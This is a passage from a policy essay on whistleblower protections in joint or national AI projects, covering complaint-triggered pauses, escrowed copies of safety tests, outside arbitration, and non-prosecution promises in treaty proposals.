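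The people receiving the complaint could order a pause of, say, 14 days if they found it credible. Without that power, a correct report might arrive in time and still fail. The leaders would object that a mistaken or resentful employee could stall the project, so the recipients should make the decision and the pause should end automatically. The project could also store a copy of every safety test with the inspector general or two member governments as it runs, so that the project director could not delete the only proof. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agreements require several parties to approve any enforcement action, and a similar rule would limit the misuse of a pause.

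A joint project could use binding arbitration by outsiders whom the project director does not appoint. They would decide both whether retaliation occurred and whether the board received accurate test results, and they would need authority to order reinstatement without letting the organization pay compensation instead. The project could use the tribunal of the International Labour Organization for employment disputes, as the IAEA does, but would need a separate panel for questions about the model. A ruling would probably arrive after the release in the example, so arbitration would protect the researcher better than the public.

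An equivalent for the national project would be harder to create. Congress could let federal judges with access to classified information hear clearance cases, since *Egan* left room for such a law, but a President would probably argue that the Constitution gives him final authority over classified information.

**A promise not to prosecute protected reports.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require member states to prevent the prosecution of whistleblowers. In a joint project, each member would have to write this promise into its criminal law, because its prosecutors follow that law and not the project's staff rules. The researcher would also need the promise to cover reports to other member governments. If she comes from the leading state and her report accuses that state, the board's other members are the only people she can usefully tell.
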